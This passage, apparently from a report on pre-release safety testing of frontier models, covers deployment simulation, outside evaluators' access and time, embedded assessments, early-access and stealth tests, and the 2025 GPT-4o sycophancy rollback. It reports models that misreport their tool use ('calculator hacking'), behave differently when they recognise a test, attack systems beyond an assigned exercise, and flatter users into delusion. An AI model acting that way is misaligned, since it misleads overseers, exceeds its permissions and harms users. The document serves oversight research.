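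The monitoring worked fairly well, but the response was slow. OpenAI has since built a central system, Control Room, that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. How much that would have helped in September depends on how much of the two and a half hours was spent deciding to stop. A test of safeguards should measure the whole sequence, including how long people take to respond.

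### Testing ordinary behaviour

Models often recognise tests of their ordinary behaviour as tests, a problem that tests of knowledge mostly don't have. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined OpenAI's safety tests of agents, which look at what an agent does when it meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of the usual worry that a model behaves well only while it thinks someone is checking.

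Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and the effect depended on whether the explanation was right. For example, a model that wrongly guesses that a test is about finishing the task by any means might ignore a warning it would normally respect. A test result can therefore make a model look more or less safe than it is, so a reviewer should read what the model wrote about the task before relying on the result.

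OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method that tests a new model on real conversations. Staff take recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, delete the last answer and have the new model write its own. Automated graders then count how often the new model misbehaves. After release, OpenAI can run the same graders on real conversations with the new model to see how well the simulation predicted its behavior.

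The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if a model misbehaved in 10 of every 100,000 answers, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations and far below the rate for traditional tests, nearly all of which it labelled as tests.

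The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), reports more mixed results. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. That assumption works well when rates change little, but reviewers mainly need warning of changes. The simulation was more accurate than the assumption for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed substantially.

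The worst error involved "calculator hacking", OpenAI's term for GPT-5.4 sometimes using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The simulation predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can probably reduce. If the simulated environment had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

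Calculator hacking is also the study's main example of finding a new problem. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reports that the simulation "would have" revealed it before release, but OpenAI ran that simulation after the model was out. Even the GPT-5.4 predictions, which OpenAI finalized before looking at the outcomes, included a change to the method made after that model's release.

The evidence of a finding before release is better for GPT-5.5. OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with coding agents, using another AI model to imitate the tools so that nothing touched live systems. It found that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI says such results have informed its safeguards and release decisions, but it doesn't name a launch it delayed or cancelled because of them.

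The method can't find rare dangers. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, but one request for help with a weapon could matter more than all the calculator hacking combined. The main study also left out business customers and developers who connect to OpenAI's models directly. Most early-access partners belong to those groups, so the study's error rates are weak evidence of how a model will behave for them.

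Staff use can reveal problems that even a good simulation would miss, because a week of work is much longer than a replayed answer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few staff a model built for long tasks. They found new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests from those failures. Internal use works as a late test if someone collects the failures and has the authority to halt access.

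### Time pressure and GPT-4o

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety team's tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

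OpenAI has also described a much longer process. In an entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it reports that more than 100 outside red teamers, speaking 45 languages, had access to various snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before deployment. Both accounts can be true, because months of red teaming on unfinished versions can turn up many problems without giving staff more time to test the model they are about to launch. As the GPT-4o case shows, the closer a version is to the final one, the less time anyone has to examine it.

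OpenAI's 2025 framework relies more on automated tests, partly because the company now releases models more often. These tests make a short review less of a problem than it was in 2024. The two-week training pause in August 2026 is good evidence that OpenAI will slow development for safety, though holding back a finished model that customers are waiting for is probably harder.

It is less clear how many people OpenAI has for this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. Automated tests still need people who can tell when a result is wrong, so a reviewer in any company should ask who will do that in the last week before launch.

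### Writing up the case for release

For a model that reaches High or Critical, OpenAI's staff add a Safeguards Report to the Capabilities Report. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each, how well it performed, the remaining risk, and any notable limits of the evidence. Before company leadership decides, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards.

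The most useful part of a test report for a reviewer is often its account of the tests' limits. A good report states which checkpoint each test used and what has changed since, which tests were saturated, and which the team ran out of time to finish. Without those details, a March result from a helpful-only snapshot can look as relevant to a June launch as a result from the week before the launch.

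OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for extending this kind of document to training, so that developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would be based on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats safety cases as a long-term goal because each new level of AI ability can bring unpredicted behaviour.

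Under the 2025 framework, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations. This gives the people who ran the tests a chance to object if something they found is missing from the case for release.

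## Giving outside evaluators enough access and time

Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer's staff have missed, because they run different tests and have no stake in the launch. But they can test only what the developer gives them. When Apollo Research examined GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI controlled which version Apollo got, how many days it had, and for how much of that time it could read the model's reasoning. "External testing" in a system card can mean three days with a nearly finished model or several months with many versions, so readers learn little from the phrase without those details.

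### What an evaluator needs

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several ways the company works with outside evaluators. Some teams run their own tests on the model. Others review OpenAI's methods and results without repeating the tests. OpenAI also asks individual experts, such as biologists, to try tasks from their own field with the model and score how useful its help would be.

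An outside team that runs its own tests needs the most from the developer. It should start on an early checkpoint, because setup takes time, and repeat the main tests on the release candidate. In the Future of Life Institute's (2025) survey of AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received both versions.

Outside evaluators, like the developer's own testers, need access to the model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI gave biology and cybersecurity testers both kinds of access to GPT-5.

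If a model fails to write a working cyberattack, its chain of thought may show whether it didn't know how or noticed the test and held back. Evaluators also need the developer's internal results, because if their own scores are far lower, they have probably set something up badly. METR got only a limited form of this comparison for GPT-5. OpenAI attested that METR's findings didn't contradict its own results, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

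If outside evaluators have no right to publish, giving them access and time may benefit only the developer. The company could put their reassuring results in the system card and leave out the others, and readers would have no way to tell.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that developers and evaluators can describe an arrangement in the same terms. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

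| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it and read its reasoning, use earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only version, switch filters on and off | Standing instructions, broad topics in the training data, how the safeguards work and perform, brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | Whether there are obvious dangers; finding none gives only basic assurance |
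| AL2 | Fine-tune it, see the probability of each word it might write, see how the filters respond | Detailed test methods, tool and model settings | At least 20 business days | A more reliable upper limit on its abilities, and how well its safeguards resist targeted attacks |
| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal workings, test the filters separately | Full internal test reports and transcripts, contents of the training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Whether it has hidden abilities, and whether the developer's reported results hold up |

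The word probabilities at AL2 help evaluators detect rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning its answer to a dangerous request with "Yes". An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, while one who can read the probabilities needs to ask only once. Fine-tuning also helps, by bringing out abilities that refusal training has hidden.

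At AL3, evaluators can study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while answering. These may contain signs of lying or deliberate underperformance even when the model's text shows none. Activations can also help evaluators find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. More time or better documents won't fully replace this access.

Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan an attack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also accidentally pass trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly control these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, logging what evaluators do and closing their accounts on a set date. They consider AL2 feasible now and suggest it for models with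 a large jump in ability, and AL1 for minor updates.

The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it closely. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to the code's standards of best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. This matching is their own interpretation, and they expect it to change. AL1, the minimum, is stricter than the label "best practice" suggests, because it requires 20 business days of access, which evaluators rarely get.

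### How long evaluators have had

Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation ...". Charnock and colleagues treat this as the normal minimum for outside evaluators. The word "most" allows exceptions, so a shorter test doesn't automatically break the code, but the developer should have a reason for it.

Most of the periods below come from miclchen, who quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. Astra's period comes from its system card. The last column is an estimate based on counting weekdays.

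| Model | Evaluator | Documented period | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work in a single week | About 5 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | About 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | About 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Access seven days before launch | 5 at most |
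| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | About 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | About 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One-week window | About 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One-week window | About 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, which tests biological risks | 8 days | About 6 |
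| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Apollo Research | Not stated | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days | 3 at most |

None of the documented periods lasted 20 working days. The two figures for o3 may agree, since 15 working days make three weeks. Several of the shortest periods belong to recent and more capable models, including Astra, but the evaluators differ and many tests have no published length, so this is not firm evidence of a downward trend. For instance, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a July assessment of GPT-5.6 that included pre-release checkpoints, but its summary doesn't give a testing period. Google said in 2024 that outside testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro had access for "a number of weeks", which could mean two or more.

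GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI launched the model 20 weekdays later, on 7 August. But METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, after about three weeks of work, and it isn't clear whether its access continued until launch.

Those last six days also matter because a developer needs time between receiving the findings and deciding on release. Without that time, it can do little except add the findings to the system card. The 20 days should therefore end before the decision, with some days left for fixes.

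Charnock and colleagues found that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Longer periods can delay a launch, though evaluators can reduce the delay by starting on an early checkpoint.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then launched the model on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because, in the system card's words, the experiments it needed "would have taken a significant amount of time". The second checkpoint arrived only eight weekdays before launch, and miclchen reports that Apollo had even less time than that for testing.

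Apollo tests for deception, which is harder to measure than knowledge of chemistry, since a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Apollo had raised this concern about the low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Once the usual tests can't distinguish an honest model from one that is good at recognising tests, an evaluator has to build new tests. Apollo probably faced the same difficulty with Opus 4.6.

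Apollo was right to decline, because a hurried all-clear would have appeared in the system card beside better evidence, and readers might have given the two equal weight. But Anthropic launched the model anyway, so the missing assessment had no visible effect on the release. A developer that considers such a test necessary should give the evaluator a checkpoint weeks earlier or wait for the result.

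### The terms in OpenAI's contracts

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. They are examples, so individual evaluators may have different terms.

The agreements require evaluators to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret. OpenAI says it couldn't otherwise share non-public models and results, which is fair. But one excerpt also makes all output from a "non-public model" confidential, which includes any version OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. Launch therefore makes it easier to publish findings about the launched version, but not about a helpful-only version or an abandoned checkpoint, even though those findings may be the best evidence of what the model can do. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

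One excerpt also makes the agreement itself confidential, so readers of a favourable report would not know what the evaluators had promised to leave out. OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing the excerpts.

Evaluators must also get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors, and it lists METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1 among those it has approved. A factual check is useful because outsiders can easily misunderstand how a company's systems work. However, the excerpt sets no limit on OpenAI's grounds for refusal and no deadline for an answer, so its wording would allow OpenAI to block or delay a report because it was embarrassing. A right to check facts and remove confidential information within, say, ten days would meet OpenAI's stated needs without giving it a veto.

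OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It argues that evaluators need stable funding. Payment never depends on the results, which removes the most direct pressure, but an evaluator that relies on OpenAI's fees still has a reason to avoid annoying the company, because OpenAI decides whether to hire it for the next model.

Donations reduce that pressure but don't remove it. METR is funded by donations, but the companies it assesses give it access and free model use, and any of them could stop cooperating.

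### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators would miss some dangers even with 20 days to test a release candidate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the models that broke into Hugging Face, because that incident happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't examine by questioning a model. Apollo proposes that outside evaluators work within the company with an employee's access.

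METR had tried something between the two approaches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer shared its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a launch was near.

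In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both went further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require certain redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

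*OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

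The terms of the evaluators' agreements differ considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also covers them and quotes OpenAI's plans for METR and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any single agreement.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish | What the company can refuse or remove |
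|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and non-public data, with access like an employee's | Its own conclusions, and whether redactions affected them | Certain sensitive information |
| Apollo at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess | Confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
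| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings | Confidential information; access outside the agreed run |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with raw reasoning; selected alignment tests and safety documents | Results on released models only | Confidential information, further access, and individual Transluce staff |
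| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-level". It can test an internal-only model but can't publish the results. An unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes to it. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can report every request for access that OpenAI declined.

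Critics objected most to the limits on talking with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

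Von Arx's objection is serious. An evaluator can use documents to answer questions they already have, but a casual conversation may reveal one nobody thought to ask. An engineer who has to go through OpenAI before speaking to Apollo may also decide to say nothing. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse lightly. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise. His conclusion seems right based on the published terms.

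Anthropic said in its announcement that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet it is also embedding evaluators from the consultancy Accenture, which it will pay at least $1 billion over five years, according to Constantin. Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which don't yet exist. Until they do, METR's findings on Anthropic deserve more weight than Accenture's where the two disagree.

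### What redactions leave for the public

Readers may have to take much of an assessment on trust even when the evaluator has this kind of access. METR's first large assessment with such access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic explained that the redacted material could speed up other developers.

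That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, and arguably a safety reason. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. The contract excerpts OpenAI published a year earlier gave evaluators no such guarantee. Even so, an outside expert can't check METR's reasoning without the withheld evidence.

In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has yet settled how to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator can't simply certify that a company meets a standard. Researchers need the underlying evidence to develop such a standard. On this view, embedded evaluators are valuable but can't substitute for publication, particularly where experts might disagree about the same data.

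Comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report supports Cotra's point. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. Still, "not yet" suggests a wider gap than the one between 1.97 and 2, and only someone with private access could have noticed this.

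### Whether outside findings change a launch

Examples of outside evaluators changing a test are easier to find than examples of them changing a release. Before launching gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few other groups have the computing power to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to review its method and results over several weeks. Their advice led OpenAI to change the final fine-tuning process. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

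In the same post, OpenAI promises to explain how outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but it doesn't identify a launch that it delayed, restricted or cancelled because of one. The clearest example of outside work influencing a release may still be from 2019, when Cornell's work on GPT-2 helped persuade OpenAI to publish the full model. OpenAI launched Astra while UK AISI was still investigating the model's attacks on software projects outside its assigned exercise, though the finding may have affected Astra's safeguards.

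Some strong disagreements have come too late to affect a release. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this rating, but published its review of that part in May, three months after the model's launch. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had almost four months earlier, on 15 July, was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

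OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September 2026, could lengthen such gaps. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles give the developer time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit at once, but less so for a judgement that the developer has underestimated a model's risk, because customers may start using the model before they learn of the disagreement.

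A developer can keep the publication delay and still use the evaluator's findings in its release decision, by requiring the main conclusions before it decides. It would then have to answer each conclusion in writing, as OpenAI did for the gpt-oss reviewers, and give those answers to whoever approves the launch.

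## Using alpha testers and early-access partners

Early customers can show a developer how a model performs on real work. A company that makes a coding tool will run the model for hours on a large, messy codebase, which an outside evaluator with three days of access can't easily reproduce. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before launching GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

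Customers mostly want to know whether a model is useful, and people can enjoy using a model that harms them. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that users had liked in tests.

### Choosing testers and agreeing terms

OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* sets out the rules for one round of early access in 2026. OpenAI invited a small group of organisations that already had an account representative at the company. Individuals couldn't join, and there was no waiting list. Taking part in an earlier alpha didn't guarantee an organisation a place in the preview.

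Approval covered specific accounts. An organisation with access through the API didn't automatically get the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This arrangement lets a developer tell which tester did what and cut off one organisation without ending the programme.

Picking existing customers as testers is quick, and the developer already knows who they are. But it fills the programme with companies that like the developer's products enough to pay for them. A more useful group would include some customers who have complained and others who work in languages or industries that the developer's staff know little about.

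Testers accept more risk than ordinary customers. OpenAI's *Service terms* offer alpha and early-access services "as-is", with no warranty that a customer's data will be secure. OpenAI normally protects API customers against copyright claims over the model's output, but not for these services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* warn that pre-release services are unsuitable for use in a live product. Anthropic's liability is limited to $1,000 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is less, so a customer who paid nothing in that period could be unable to recover any money.

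Neither company's general terms clearly forbid testers from putting the model in a live product. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI left this to its agreement with each organisation. An alpha contract should settle it explicitly, because the tester's own users haven't agreed to try an unfinished model.

Contracts may also require secrecy, which can protect a launch date but can stop a tester from warning people. Anthropic originally had users of Claude Mythos Preview sign confidentiality agreements. About 50 organisations were using the model to look for security flaws, and the flaws they found could put other people at risk. Representative Josh Gottheimer complained to Anthropic that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic loosened the terms in May 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*.

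Anthropic said the request for confidentiality came from partners. That is plausible, since few companies want their unfixed flaws made public. But a contract can require testers to keep those details secret and still let them warn regulators and anyone in danger. Including that exception from the start is better than adding it after a complaint.

### Safeguards, logs and reports

Customers should normally get a near-final version with its launch safeguards. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the safeguards OpenAI used for the preview. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, scanned every conversation for signs of biological, chemical or cyber attacks. In the two larger versions of GPT-5.6, a second classifier monitored the model's internal activations and could pause an answer while another model checked it. If a user behaved suspiciously, OpenAI could review their other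 conversations and ban them.

OpenAI warned participants that these checks would sometimes delay or block legitimate requests, and it asked for feedback. Customers are good at finding this kind of error, because a biologist whose routine question gets no answer will complain. They are much worse at finding dangerous requests that the filters let through, because most have no reason to make such requests and their contracts may forbid it.

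The developer may replace the checkpoint during an alpha, so the logs should record which checkpoint, standing instructions and safeguards each session used.

Some business customers don't want the developer to keep any of their conversations. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required businesses using Claude Fable 5 to let it keep conversations for 30 days, though it later announced a softer version of the rule. OpenAI lets approved businesses opt out of having their prompts and replies logged. These policies cover released models, but a developer must also decide whether to keep logs during an alpha. Without them, it learns only what testers notice and report. Insisting on logs seems reasonable for an unreleased model, and customers who can't accept that can wait for the launch.

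Permission to read conversations for safety should be separate from permission to train on them. Anthropic has an opt-in setting that lets it use customers' data, including for training. An alpha could use a similar setting for training while requiring all testers to accept safety logging.

Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. Participants in the GPT-5.6 preview sent product feedback to their account representative. They sent technical problems to OpenAI Support, with a request ID and timestamp so that staff could find the exchange. OpenAI's instructions gave no separate route for safety concerns. If a customer mentions that the model deleted a folder but that they restored it, the account representative might pass this on as a minor bug or not at all.

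A short form would help testers report whether the model did anything without permission, misreported its work, or gave advice that could have hurt someone. Safety reviewers should get those reports directly and have the authority to pause the alpha. They should also read a random sample of sessions, because testers can't report a fault they haven't noticed.

### Testing a model under a false name

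Some developers let the public try an unreleased model without revealing who made it. On 3 April 2025 OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many developers' models, began offering a free coding model under the name Quasar Alpha. OpenRouter's *"Stealth" model* (2025) describes this as the first time all its users could try a model before its public release. OpenRouter logged every prompt and answer and collected feedback on the chat platform Discord. Eleven days later, OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) identified Quasar Alpha and a second model, Optimus Alpha, as tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

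OpenRouter had about 24 hours to remove clues to the model's origin, according to Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025). OpenRouter changed the format of error messages and the message IDs, which would otherwise have begun with a prefix that OpenAI uses. Some experts still worked out the model's origin, partly from how it split text into pieces.

Hiding the name lets people judge the answers without being swayed by the developer's reputation. But anyone who accepted OpenRouter's terms could use Quasar Alpha, so in practice this was an anonymous general release. Users faced the same risks as after an official launch, with less information. OpenAI then launched GPT-4.1 before publishing a safety report on it, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). A developer should finish its full review before an anonymous test open to everyone.

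Users of anonymous models may not know who has their data. In March 2026 developers speculated that Hunter Alpha, an anonymous model on OpenRouter, came from the Chinese company DeepSeek (TechCentral, *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, 2026), but it belonged to Xiaomi. In August another anonymous model, Ox Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter and in the coding tool OpenCode, and users sent it billions of tokens (pieces of text) within days.

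SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) found three different sets of promises about that data. According to OpenRouter's page for the model, the provider kept users' prompts but didn't train on them. OpenRouter's broader terms for anonymous models allowed training, while OpenCode advertised that the provider kept nothing. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* pointed out that data protection law requires European businesses to have a contract with a named processor, which is impossible if the provider is anonymous.

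OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, updated on 14 September, allows a provider to train on users' content only if the model's listing discloses it. Users get free access in exchange for their data, and OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a code before passing the data on.

The agreement also forbids users from getting around the model's safeguards or submitting health or financial information. Both rules are sensible, but they make the test less useful as safety evidence because they exclude deliberate attacks and many of the personal conversations in which a model can do the most harm.

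Anonymous tests also take place on the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* lets developers enter unreleased models under codenames. A test normally runs until the model has at least 1,000 votes. Arena then gives the developer the results privately and shares conversations from the test after removing personal data.

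Developers may enter several variants and publicly release only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Picking the highest of 27 scores is enough on its own to exaggerate a model's quality. If all 27 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the winner would score on average about two standard errors above its true level.

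Arena replied in *Our response* that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models in 2025 for Cohere, where most of the study's researchers worked. Some of these may have been variants that Singh and colleagues submitted to measure the effect. Equal access is a fair answer to the charge of favouritism, but the winning variant's score is still too high.

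Meta had also tuned its Llama 4 entry to appeal to human voters. Arena criticised Meta for not making that clearer, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Arena now lists an unreleased model on its leaderboard only if the developer confirms in writing that the public will get the identical model. It also collects new votes after launch.

Even with those rules, the votes measure only which answer people prefer. A model can win votes by being agreeable, and OpenAI ran into this problem later in April 2025.

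### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some ChatGPT users. One version, which staff called HH, did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times.

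For the update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers to the signals that reward the model during training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). In some cases, the model's memory of a user's earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

Accounts differ on what the expert spot checks found. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the Times report, says that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

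People whose job was to judge the model had doubts, but OpenAI overruled them and launched it because users in the A/B test liked it. Their warning was specific according to the Times, but vague by OpenAI's account. The company had no sycophancy test in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models forbid sycophancy.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Georgetown Law collected examples that users reported. One user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another said that after an hour of conversation, the model insisted they were a divine messenger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy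 in GPT‑4o*.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman called the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and on Tuesday he announced that the rollback was complete for free users, Fortune reported.

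OpenAI was able to respond quickly after releasing the model because it had an older version ready. But for those few days, ChatGPT's users were testing the update without having agreed to do so.

### Why users' approval hid the fault

Most faults annoy people and lower a model's ratings, but flattery can raise them. When the model praised a bad plan, the praise was pleasant to read, and the user often couldn't tell that a more honest answer would have been better.

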